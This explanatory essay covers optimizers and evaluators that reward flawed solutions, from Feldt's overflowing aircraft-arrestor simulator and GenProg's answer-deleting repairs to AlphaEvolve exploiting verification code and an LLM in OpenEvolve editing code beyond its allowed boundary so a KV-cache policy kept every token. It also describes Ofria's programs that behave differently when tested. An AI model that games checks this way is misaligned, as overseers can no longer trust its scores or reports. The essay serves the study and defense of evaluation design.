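A candidate can also produce a number that the simulator cannot handle. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), Robert Feldt of Chalmers University in Sweden used evolution to write control programs for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer sets the pressure on the drums. Each program had to stop aircraft weighing between 4,000 and 25,000 kg and arriving at 30 to 100 meters per second. It had to stop them within 335 meters, keep the force on the cable below 360 kN, slow the pilot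 by no more than 2.8 g, and stay within a limit on the force on the hook. The evaluator added up penalties for missing these requirements, so a perfect program scored zero.

Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but evolution almost immediately produced nearly perfect programs, which seemed able to stop even heavy bombers efficiently. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he suspected the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, some programs created a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero. The evaluator then recorded no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot.

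A zero force would not strain the cable, but it would leave the aircraft moving, so it does not fully explain a perfect score. Feldt later gave a slightly different account, in which the programs output NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined calculations such as zero divided by zero. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, NaN never counts as exceeding a limit, so a force of NaN would meet the 360 kN limit and a stopping distance of NaN would meet the 335-meter limit. The two accounts may describe the same fault, because Feldt's system ran in Java, where a floating-point number that grows too large becomes infinity, and infinity minus infinity gives NaN.

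A basic physics check would have exposed either version. Stopping an aircraft with the maximum permitted energy, 88.1 million joules, within 335 meters takes an average force of at least 263 kN. A simulated aircraft that stops with no force on its cable violates conservation of energy.

Feldt repaired the fault, and the task turned out to be as hard as he had expected. In the experiment he published, he tested each of 80 evolved programs on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. The best program failed on 392 of them, the worst failed on 3,609, and the average was about 1,300. Other researchers in Feldt's department had already used the simulator, and he had ported it from C to Java. It also left out the stretch of the tape and the inertia of the hydraulics, simplifications that Feldt knew about. Feldt calls an evaluation environment of this kind a "single point of failure", since every program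 that evolution produces depends on it. A follow-up study, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), used evolved programs to question the braking requirements themselves.

### Carbon atoms at one point

According to Lehman and colleagues, physicists working with the computer scientist William Punch used an algorithm to search for a carbon molecule. They hoped for something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms, but the algorithm put every atom at the same point. The physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked in return why the physics model had not ruled out that case.

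A common formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance r, the Buckingham potential, illustrates how a respectable model can fail in this way:

U(r) = A e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. With suitable constants, the formula can describe atoms at normal distances well. But as r approaches zero, the repulsion never exceeds A, while the attraction grows without limit. The formula therefore assigns the lowest possible energy to atoms that coincide.

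Someone using the formula to simulate ordinary matter might never discover that it makes atoms attract each other at very short distances. Atoms that start at normal distances would have to cross a high barrier of repulsion first, and at ordinary temperatures they don't have the energy to do so. An evolutionary algorithm that sets the atoms' coordinates directly can place them on the far side of the barrier. Whether or not the physicists used this particular formula, years of successful simulations would not have shown that their model was safe for such a search.

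### Checkerboards in structural design

Structural engineers encountered a simulator error whose results were less obviously wrong than atoms at a single point. The designs looked plausible enough that some experts thought they were good. The error arose in *topology optimization*, a method for deciding where to put a limited amount of material to make a part, such as a beam or bracket, as stiff as possible.

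The engineer divides the available space into N small cells and gives each a density ρᵢ, where 1 means solid and a value near 0 means empty. The finite-element method, a standard way to calculate how structures deform, treats each cell as an element with a simple pattern of movement. In a common version, described by Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, the problem is

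minimize f(ρ) = Fᵀ K(ρ)⁻¹ F, with K(ρ) = Σᵢ ρᵢᵖ Kᵢ

subject to Σᵢ ρᵢ vᵢ ≤ V* and ρ_min ≤ ρᵢ ≤ 1

F is the load, Kᵢ is the stiffness matrix of a solid element, vᵢ is its volume, and V* is the volume of material available. K(ρ)⁻¹F gives the displacements, so f is large when the structure deforms a lot under the load and small when it is stiff. Designers usually want each element to be either solid or empty, and the exponent p makes intermediate densities inefficient. With p = 3, a half-density element uses half the material of a solid one but provides only one-eighth of the stiffness.

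The optimal designs often contained areas in which solid and empty cells alternated like the squares of a checkerboard. Sigmund and Petersson credit two papers with showing that bad numerical modeling caused these checkerboards, which researchers had at first believed might be some kind of optimal microstructure. That idea was plausible because theory predicts that dividing material more finely, with more and smaller holes, generally makes a structure more efficient. The first paper, by Díaz and Sigmund in 1995, compared the calculated stiffness of checkerboards with that of uniformly distributed material and concluded that the checkerboards were artificially stiff. The second, by Jog and Haber in 1996, reached a similar conclusion with a more general theory.

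The false stiffness comes from the way simple elements connect. The program calculates displacements at the four corner nodes of each square element and interpolates between them. Two solid squares that touch diagonally share a node, which the program treats as a perfect joint. Real squares touching at a single point would have no material there to carry a force.

A short calculation shows how large the error can be. When a checkerboard of four-node elements is stretched evenly, the two solid squares at each shared corner exert equal and opposite forces, so every node is in balance and the pattern stretches like a continuous sheet. Because half of its cells are solid, it stores half the energy of a solid sheet and appears half as stiff. No arrangement of half the material could be stiffer in every direction. With p = 3, an even gray area with the same amount of material has one-eighth of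 the solid stiffness, so the checkerboard appears four times as stiff as the gray area.

The crudest remedy is to smooth the image of the finished design. Many commercial programs did this automatically, but Sigmund and Petersson advise against it because it doesn't fix the underlying problem. The optimizer still chose the design based on a stiffness that the design doesn't have.

More accurate elements address the cause of the checkerboards. Elements with eight or nine nodes mostly prevent them but take much more computing time. If a penalty exponent p is used, these elements work only when p is low enough, below 2.29 in one example from Díaz and Sigmund. Grouping elements into patches takes less computing time, but it weakens the checkerboards without removing them.

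Sigmund's own remedy, a filter borrowed from image processing, changes the information the optimizer uses at each iteration. The optimizer decides where to add material from the sensitivities ∂f/∂ρᵢ, which give the effect of a small change in each cell's density. The filter replaces the sensitivity of cell k with a weighted average over nearby cells:

filtered ∂f/∂ρₖ = (1 / (ρₖ Σᵢ Hᵢ)) · Σᵢ Hᵢ ρᵢ ∂f/∂ρᵢ, where Hᵢ = r_min − dist(k, i)

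The sum covers cells within a distance r_min of cell k. Neighboring cells then receive similar values, so the optimizer gains little by filling one and emptying the next. The filter is easy to program and takes little extra computing time.

It also helps with a difficulty that perfect elements would not remove. When engineers divided the same beam into 5,400 elements instead of 600, they got a different design with many more thin members, rather than a sharper picture of the same one. The original problem, in which every point is either solid or empty, generally has no optimum, because one can keep improving a design by adding smaller holes, and a finer grid allows more of them. Unlike the checkerboards, which came from the simulator, this difficulty arises because the mathematical problem itself doesn't limit fine detail. Engineers can add a limit by restricting the total length of the design's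 edges or how fast the density may change from place to place. The limit on edges is hard to set in advance and still allows thin bars in places. The limit on density changes has been proven to make checkerboards fade as the grid gets finer, but it can add 2N constraints and is too slow for practical work.

When Sigmund and Petersson wrote their survey, nobody had proved that the filtered problem had a solution. They still recommended the filter, but warned that with heuristic methods "one simply produces pictures that people want to see", without knowing what problem the pictures solve. Bourdin's *Filters* reports a 2001 proof that solutions exist when a filter is applied within the equations for the structure's equilibrium, and that the finite-element results converge to them. Checkerboards still appear in practice. SIMULIA's *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, part of the manual for a commercial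 design program, shows a checkerboarded beam, warns that it is not a valid design, and offers a filter to prevent it.

### Models learned from data

Díaz and Sigmund could trace the false stiffness to a particular assumption because the finite-element method starts from known equations. Designers of materials, molecules or proteins may have no such equations, or may find them too slow to solve for millions of candidates. They can instead use a *learned surrogate*, a model such as a neural network that is trained on past measurements or simulations and used in place of new ones. Its errors depend largely on which examples it was trained on.

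Suppose that adding a fraction x of some ingredient increases a material's strength by x − x², in suitable units, and that a laboratory has tested values of x from 0 to 0.2. The straight line 0.8x fits these results with an error of at most 0.01. Researchers usually test a surrogate by comparing its predictions with data held back from the fitting, and the line would pass easily because the held-back data come from the same range. An optimizer free to choose any x from 0 to 1 would pick x = 1, where the line predicts a gain of 0.8 but the true gain is zero.

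A neural network can fit the tested range more closely than a straight line, but it still has no data beyond that range. Real design problems also have far more than one variable. A protein of 100 amino acids, with 20 choices at each position, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, so any collection of measured proteins leaves almost all of them untested. A second surrogate would not necessarily help, since models trained on the same data can make the same errors on untested designs.

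Keeping the search close to the data reduces the risk. If the optimizer can search only up to x = 0.25, the predicted gain is 0.2 and the actual gain is 0.1875, which is still better than the best tested value of 0.16. But this limit excludes the true optimum, a gain of 0.25 at x = 0.5. The laboratory could also make the material the surrogate recommends and add the result to the data. Testing x = 1 would reveal the error, and a curve fitted through that result and those at 0 and 0.2 would be exactly x − x². One test is enough here because the example has one variable and a simple formula. With thousands of variables, correcting one error may only lead the optimizer to another, as happened when the physicists patched their carbon model.

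## How can a solution pass every stated constraint and test and still be wrong?

Lehman and colleagues describe how Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that would walk on legs or crawl like snakes. He scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some turned the fall into a somersault, which carried them further. Even a perfect simulator would not have produced the walking creatures he hoped for, because the score rewarded speed however the creature achieved it.

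A rough calculation shows why height helped. When a rigid pole of height H topples about its foot, its center moves sideways by H/2. Over ten seconds, its average speed is H/20 per second, so a pole twice as tall scores twice as much without using any muscle. The specification didn't limit height or require the energy to come from the creature's own movements. Sims fixed the second omission by letting each creature settle at the start of the simulation, until it had used up the energy of its initial stance, before rewarding motion.

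### Scoring a jump

Peter Krcah, of Charles University in Prague, followed Sims's work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that stood still won because its center of gravity was high from the start.

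Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, so that a motionless tower would gain nothing. Some of the new winners were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as high. He watched them and saw that they weren't jumping either. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up, where its height counted as a jump.

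Two other plausible formulas have similar loopholes. The first two rows of this table come from Krcah's experiments, and the last two are hypothetical.

| Score | A creature that does well without jumping |
|---|---|
| Greatest height of the center of gravity | A tall tower that stands still |
| Greatest height of the block that started lowest | A top-heavy pole that falls and swings its foot upward |
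| Greatest rise of the center of gravity above its starting height | A folded creature that straightens up |
| Greatest height of the body's lowest part at any moment | A tall creature that pulls up its foot while it falls |

A person can do what the last row describes by dropping quickly into a squat, which lifts both feet off the floor for an instant. Even if the last two conditions had to be met at the same moment, a creature could still pass by slowly standing up from a crouch and then dropping with its feet tucked in. Anyone can recognize a jump, but defining one for every body an optimizer might build is much harder.

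### Rocks and wings

The lens over 20 meters thick came from a similar omission. Lehman and colleagues describe another case, from geophysics, in which Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. His fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, based on how the waves align. The algorithm produced layouts with very high scores, and the experimenters were delighted until an expert looked at them. The layouts were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, and the expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could take them for a solution.

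Different rock layouts can produce the same echoes. A sound wave that travels straight down to a layer at depth d and back, at speed v, takes a time of 2d/v. A layer 1,000 meters down, under rock that carries sound at 2,000 meters per second, returns an echo after one second. So does a layer 1,500 meters down under rock that carries sound at 3,000 meters per second. Recordings from several places on the surface would separate these two cases, but a model with enough freely shaped rocks can fit the extra recordings too. Geologists use what they know about how rocks form to narrow the possibilities, but the score included none of that knowledge. The mistake could also be harder to catch than an impractical lens. An engineer can decline to build a proposed lens, but a rock layout is a claim about what is already underground, and a less bizarre layout with the same score might have persuaded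 the expert and still been false.

A specification can also leave out most of the conditions in which people will use a design. Engineers who minimize the drag of a wing at a single speed take this risk. Suppose that d, between 0 and 20, measures how closely a wing's shape is tailored to that speed, and that u is the aircraft's departure from it as a fraction. Let the drag be

D = 100 − d + 400 d u²

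At the design speed, u is zero, and the optimizer chooses d = 20 for a drag of 80. At speeds 10 percent faster or slower, the same wing has a drag of 160, while a wing with d = 0 has a drag of 100 at every speed. The tailored wing is worse whenever the speed is off by more than 5 percent. The drag calculation is correct, but the problem specification is flawed because it scores the wing only at the design speed. Scoring it at three speeds would reveal the problem in this example, but with a more flexible shape, the drag between those speeds could still be high.

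### Programs that pass their tests

Programmers are used to this difficulty because they normally check a program on a limited number of examples. GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing software, takes a faulty program and a set of tests, varies the code, and favors the versions that pass the most tests. It often succeeds. However, when MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order.

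The people who wrote the test presumably had human programmers in mind, who would never submit such a repair. Closing the loophole takes more than one added requirement. If the output must also have the same length as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If every output number must also appear in the input, it can repeat the first number. If every input number must also appear in the output, a program that receives 2, 1, 2 can return 1, 1, 2. The test describes sorting completely only if it checks both that the output is in order and that each number occurs equally often in both lists.

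Even this complete description covers only the output. One project limited each candidate's processor time to prevent runaway computation, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program does no computation. The candidate that deleted the files of correct answers did more damage, because once every program had a perfect score, the scores no longer distinguished the ones that worked. Lehman and colleagues write that in all these cases the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs after they changed the fitness function or prohibited certain behavior.

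A less obvious false repair removes something the tests don't use. Suppose a picture viewer crashes on damaged files of one format, and the test set includes a damaged file of that format but no intact one. A patch that deletes all the code for reading the format prevents the crash and passes every test, but users can no longer open intact files of that format. More generally, a program can pass any finite set of input-output tests by storing the expected answers, so passing them all is weak evidence that it handles other inputs correctly, unless there is reason to think it wasn't fitted to the tests.

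A solution can also pass by exploiting the order of the tests. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learned during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation, so that the answers could not be inherited. Some networks still did very well with almost no connections, while ignoring most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated, and these networks reversed their response after each reward or punishment. That rule would be right only about half the time on a shuffled sequence with equal numbers of both, and shuffling the objects solved the problem.

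Charles Ofria's experiment with self-copying computer programs was harder to repair. He wanted to study how the programs coped with harmful mutations, without interference from mutants that copied themselves faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared.

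Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one, but copying rates continued to improve. Performing certain tasks let a program run faster, and programs evolved that performed them only some of the time. In a simple model, a mutant that performs such a task with probability p looks slow in the test with probability 1 − p and is fast afterward with probability p. The probability of both is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½, where one mutant in four passes the test and then copies itself faster. Ofria needed to know what a mutant could do, which a single test couldn't show. He eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, during normal operation, any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

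A score can also depend on other people's software. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by immediately choosing a very distant square. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. Each crash counted as a forfeit, so the program won without being good at five-in-a-row.

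### Language models that write the candidates

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a large language model to edit programs instead of making random edits, which usually break them. As *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains, the user supplies a few simple programs and the code of the evaluator, which stays fixed. In each round, the system gives the language model some of the better programs, along with any advice from the user, and the model writes new versions. The evaluator scores these, and the best become the starting points for later rounds.

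Mathematicians often look for an object with some extreme property, such as a graph with as many edges as possible but no triangles. AlphaEvolve can write a program that builds the object directly, but Georgiev and colleagues usually had it write programs that search for one. Each search program starts from the best object found so far and has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve it. These searches run inside AlphaEvolve's own search for better programs. The language model writes thousands of programs at most, but each may try millions of objects, and the same evaluator judges them all.

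According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the team had tried the method on 67 problems by late May 2025. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them and matched it on 36.

The team also encountered what it calls a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve scored well by exploiting faults in the evaluator. Terence Tao, a member of the team, wrote in a blog post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale* that the system was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's verification code. Some evaluators used cheap language models, whose unreliable answers also produced false successes. Other users have had similar trouble. A mathematician interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) ran an experiment that produced a program that redefined the length of a list. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*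 (2026) reports unintended loopholes in a search through about 2,500 designs for detectors that monitor a language model. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a related system, says users must design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand.

### Between the points of a grid

One of the loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues mention is easy to reproduce. Many problems ask for a function that is never negative. A simple evaluator can't try every value of x, so it tries some of them. Take f(x) = (x − 0.5)² − 0.01 and test it at six evenly spaced points from 0 to 1:

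| x | f(x) | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | −0.01 | No |
| 0.6 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.24 | Yes |

The function passes even though it is negative everywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Exact arithmetic would not expose the fault, because all six tested values are already exact.

A finer grid helps less than one might expect. If neighboring points are a distance h apart and c lies midway between two of them, the function

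f(x) = A [(x − c)² − h²/4]

is zero at those two points and positive at all the others, but falls to −Ah²/4 at c. Making the grid ten times finer reduces this dip by a factor of 100, and an optimizer can restore it by making A 100 times larger. The finer grid gives real protection only if something also limits how sharply the function may bend.

Small violations can matter a great deal when the result is a mathematical bound. One of the 67 problems concerns a constant C that relates a non-negative function's integral to how strongly the function overlaps with a reversed copy of itself. Every non-negative function gives an upper limit on C. Before this work, mathematicians knew that C lay between 1.28 and 1.50992. If a function with unnoticed negative values gave a limit of 1.2, the conflict with the proven lower bound would reveal the error. But a limit of 1.45 would look like a discovery,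 because it falls within the known range.

Tolerances create a similar gap. Tao describes a problem about polygons in which every vertex must have four other vertices at the same distance from it. Computers store most distances only approximately, so the team's first evaluator allowed for small differences. Such an evaluator might accept a wrong answer if the polygon is small enough. In a regular pentagon with sides of length s, each vertex has two others at distance s and two at about 1.618s, so the pentagon is not a solution. But if the evaluator accepts differences of up to 10⁻⁹, a pentagon with sides of length 10⁻⁹ passes, because its distances differ by only about 0.62 × 10⁻⁹.

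Measuring the difference as a fraction of the distance would exclude the tiny pentagon, but not an eight-sided polygon whose vertices form two tight groups of four, far apart. Each vertex is then almost exactly the same distance from all four vertices in the opposite group. A stricter tolerance would not solve this, because the optimizer can tighten the groups to meet it.

Researchers often design evaluators to reward near misses. Georgiev and colleagues also looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting the ones that touched, because it registered small improvements. Thompson and Layzell had rewarded partial success in their circuits for the same reason. A search may need that kind of score to make progress, even though a high score doesn't guarantee that the object has the required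 property.

### A ranking that counted the steps

Tests on a finite number of cases are even weaker evidence when the aim is a general theorem. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve to explore an open problem in geometry. The curve y² = x³ + x² crosses itself at the origin, so the origin is a singular point. Substituting y = xt turns the equation into x²(t² − x − 1) = 0, which describes a smooth curve and an extra line, x = 0. Mathematicians call this substitution a blow-up and the extra line an exceptional divisor. More complicated shapes need many successive blow-ups.

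To prove that the process ends, mathematicians look for a *ranking function*, which assigns each singularity a value that falls as the blow-ups proceed and cannot fall forever. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that every singularity can be removed in ordinary arithmetic. The question remains open in four or more dimensions for arithmetic where adding p ones together gives 0. Bérczi worked on a simplified version with p = 3, using a simulator that described each state by 26 numbers and followed each example for up to 30 blow-ups. Requiring the value to fall at every step proved too strict, so his final rule required it to reach a new low at least once every few steps, typically five.

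In the first few runs, the evolved functions exploited signals that changed with time, such as the number of exceptional divisors created so far. If every blow-up adds one divisor, then the value 31 − n, where n is the number of blow-ups so far, falls at every step and stays positive throughout a 30-step simulation. This happens for any singularity, even one that never improves. Such a function scores well because it meets the requirement of steady descent, but it measures only how long the simulation has been running.

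Bérczi restricted the functions to the fixed list of 26 numbers and evaluated each function twice on the same input, rejecting it if the answers differed. The repeated evaluation rules out hidden memory and randomness, but it would not rule out a clock included among the inputs, because 31 − n always gives the same answer for the same n. Bérczi's final functions still use some information about past divisors, such as their total multiplicity, because in genuine proofs of this kind the exceptional divisor legitimately carries a record of earlier blow-ups. Repeating the evaluation can't show whether such a number describes the singularity or only tracks time, so a geometer has to decide.

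Perfect scores could still mislead after these cheats were removed. One evolved function had no violations on any of 71 test singularities, but its values varied continuously. A continuous value can fall from 1 to ½ to ¼ and so on forever, so its descent would not prove that the process ends. Bérczi then obtained a function with discrete values that also had no violations on the 71, and formulated a conjecture from it. He later found a counterexample, which he added to the test set along with other difficult cases, bringing the total to 100. A new search found a function with no violations on any of them. He presents the general claim about this function as a conjecture.

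If the 71 cases had been a random sample and the function had been fixed in advance, 71 successes would have justified 95 percent confidence that it failed on fewer than about 4.2 percent of singularities, and 100 successes would have lowered that figure to about 3 percent. A theorem must hold without exception, so neither result would have proved one. But neither condition held, since Bérczi chose the cases deliberately and the search selected the function because it passed them.

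### A compression method that kept everything

A 2026 experiment on language models had a much simpler flaw. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, and uses them to generate its answer. For long prompts, these stored lists, together called the *KV cache*, can take up as much memory as the model itself. An *eviction policy* determines which tokens to drop from the cache to save memory.

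In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. They scored the policies on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that require a model to find and use information in long texts. In two runs, the evolved policies were instructed to discard 88 percent of the cache and scored 95.6, while the model with its full cache scored 95.7.

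The researchers found this suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the policies kept and found that both kept all of them. A correct policy rearranges the token positions so that the k most important come last, and returns only those k. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, k would be 491. The language model had deleted the few characters of code that select the last k, so the function returned the entire rearranged list. The surrounding program did not enforce the memory limit itself, and the evaluator measured the quality of the answers without counting the tokens kept.

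Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters, added a check on the number of tokens, and retested the two policies. The scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. The best policy from their other experiments scored 84.6 at the same level of compression, and the existing methods they tested ranged from 42.2 to 70.6. Of the two policies that had seemed successful, one was therefore ordinary and the other was worse than every existing method tested.

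The same fault returned in a longer run, even though Poudel and colleagues had moved the selection code outside the part of the file that the language model was supposed to edit. Comments in the file marked the boundary, but OpenEvolve did not enforce it, and its standard instructions to the model didn't mention it. At iteration 1,073, the leading policy scored about 90.7 and actually discarded 83 percent of the cache. By iteration 1,264, the language model had rewritten the code outside that boundary, and the search replaced the leading policy with one that scored about 95.6 but kept every token.

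This second failure illustrates a general danger of evolutionary search described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026). A single candidate with an inflated score can spread its trick through the population. Even if someone eventually removes it, the search may have spent most of its time improving that candidate's descendants.

Poudel and colleagues now treat a wrong number of tokens as invalid output instead of giving it a low score. Policies that judge each token separately must return exactly the permitted number. Other policies keep or drop whole blocks of 20 tokens, so they can't always match the limit. The stated rule for these policies requires the positions to be valid, distinct and equal in number across the prompts processed together. A list of every token meets those conditions, so the protection against keeping too many tokens depends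 on nobody changing the code that chooses the blocks. An upper limit of the permitted number plus one block would remove that dependence.

### Failures that the evaluator skipped

An evaluator's standards can be too loose before any search begins. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several AI agents work on the same problem and share notes. To compare it with other methods, they adopted an existing set of computer engineering tasks, and they found several bugs in its evaluators while integrating and testing them.

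One task was to distribute AI models among graphics processors to balance the load. If a candidate program crashed or ran out of time on a test case, the evaluator skipped that case and averaged the rest. A program that handled two easy cases well and crashed on eight hard ones could therefore beat a program that handled all ten reasonably well. Qu and colleagues replaced each skipped case with a penalty of one million.

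Another task was to schedule database transactions so that the whole batch finished as early as possible. Some transactions must run in a particular order because they read or change the same data. With T as the finishing time, the score was

score = 1,000,000 / (1 + T)

The evaluator applied this formula even when a schedule violated the required order. A valid schedule that finished at T = 999 would score 1,000, while an invalid one that finished at T = 99 would score 10,000. Invalid schedules now score zero.

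A third task involved language models made of many specialized parts, called experts, which run on different processors. The goal was to spread the work evenly, copying the busiest experts where necessary. If a candidate program made no copy of an expert, the evaluator left that expert out of the calculation. For example, if one expert receives 70 percent of the work and three others receive 10 percent each, a program that drops the busy one leaves three equal loads. The balance looks perfect, although most of the work is not assigned to any processor. The corrected evaluator assigns all of a missing expert's work to a single place, which produces the worst possible imbalance.

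Qu and colleagues found these bugs in testing, so the bugs are evidence that a search could have exploited them, but not that one did. The bugs also suggest that scores from the original evaluators need checking before anyone compares them with scores from the corrected evaluators.

CORAL keeps its grading code where the agents can't read or change it, which reduces opportunities for tampering. A similar barrier would have protected the answer files that GenProg's candidate deleted, but it wouldn't have prevented the skipped test cases, because a program can crash on the hard ones without access to the grading code.

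## Why does a wider search find more flaws?

The bugs that Qu and colleagues found in their evaluators could spoil a result only if some candidate triggered them, and a search that tries more candidates is more likely to include one that does. A wider search also magnifies the small inaccuracies that almost every evaluator has. To compare these effects, write any candidate's score, as with the simulated designs, as its true value V plus an error e:

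U = V + e

For a set of software tests, e is the credit a program earns without working properly.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company must choose one of three projects, all worth exactly zero. The analysts' estimates are unbiased, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the company picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 too high on average, because choosing the highest estimate favors projects whose errors happen to be positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

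The curse weakens when the options really differ, since the best one can then rank first without luck. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 for these cases, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures because their simulation model had contained an error.

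An optimizer may choose among far more than three options. Let V and e be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that their sum U has variance 2. The average score of the best of n candidates is then √2 times the expected largest of n standard normal draws. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates that expected value as (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. Because V and e have the same distribution and U is their sum, each contributes half of the winner's score on average.

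| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average of the best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A wider search finds a better solution, but also leads to more disappointment for anyone who takes these scores at face value. Under these assumptions, picking the highest score is still the best choice, and halving that score gives a realistic estimate of the winner's value. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian corrections of this kind, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so a correction can alter the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others. *Inference on Winners* develops estimates and confidence intervals that account for how the winner was selected, for instance when researchers report the best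 of several policies in a randomized trial.

### A loophole in one candidate in 100,000

The same example can also include a rare loophole. One candidate in 100,000 triggers it and receives a score of 10, whatever its true value. Ordinary candidates almost never score that high, so a search that includes a candidate with the loophole will almost always return one. The chance that at least one of n independent candidates triggers the loophole is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. The candidates that trigger it are otherwise ordinary, so their true value averages zero.

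| Candidates | Chance of meeting the loophole | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | almost 0 |

The average true value peaks at about 7,000 candidates and then falls. A search of a million candidates does hardly better than a random pick, even though the evaluator is no worse than before on 99.999 percent of candidates. An engineer who tested the evaluator on 1,000 random candidates would have a 1 percent chance of seeing the problem.

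Real optimizers don't draw candidates independently. An evolutionary algorithm may reach a loophole much sooner if each step toward it raises the score, or never reach it if the intermediate steps score badly.

Drug researchers have encountered the rare-loophole problem on a very large scale. In *docking*, a program estimates how well each molecule in a library fits a protein, and chemists then make and test some of the top scorers. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) considers molecules that "cheat" by exploiting gaps in the scoring function. If one molecule in 100,000 cheats, a library of a million contains 10 cheating molecules and a library of a billion contains 10,000. Chemists who tested the top 100 would waste 10 tests with the smaller library and all 100 with the larger one.

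Their real screens followed this pattern. As they docked larger libraries, the scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily, but the very best scores improved faster, and the molecules with those scores were cheats. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 receptor protein, over 98 percent of the top 100 were in the wrong chemical form, with a hydrogen atom misplaced. Such cases almost disappeared below rank 100,000. Lyu and colleagues point out that if cheats were more common, the control tests researchers usually run before a large screen would find them. The type of cheat also varied from protein to protein, so fixing one flaw would not necessarily prevent cheats in the next screen.

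Wider screens have nevertheless found better molecules. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* compared a screen of 1.7 billion molecules with one of 99 million against the same enzyme. In the larger screen, twice the proportion of tested molecules worked, and those that worked were more potent. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also reports more potent molecules from a library of 2.6 billion than from one of 7 million, although the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library. Chemists can tolerate some cheats because they measure whether each chosen molecule binds to the protein, so a cheat wastes only one test. People who have only the score would accept the cheat.

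### When errors are small everywhere

A limit on the error of every candidate would make the width of the search irrelevant. Suppose U never differs from V by more than ε. Let x be the candidate with the highest score and y the one with the highest true value. Then

V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε ≥ U(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε

The middle step holds because x scored at least as high as y, and the other two follow from the limit on the error. The chosen solution is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best, whether the optimizer tried a hundred candidates or a billion. No tighter bound is possible in general. If errors can reach 1 point, a candidate worth 88 and one worth 90 can both score 89, so the optimizer may choose the one worth 88.

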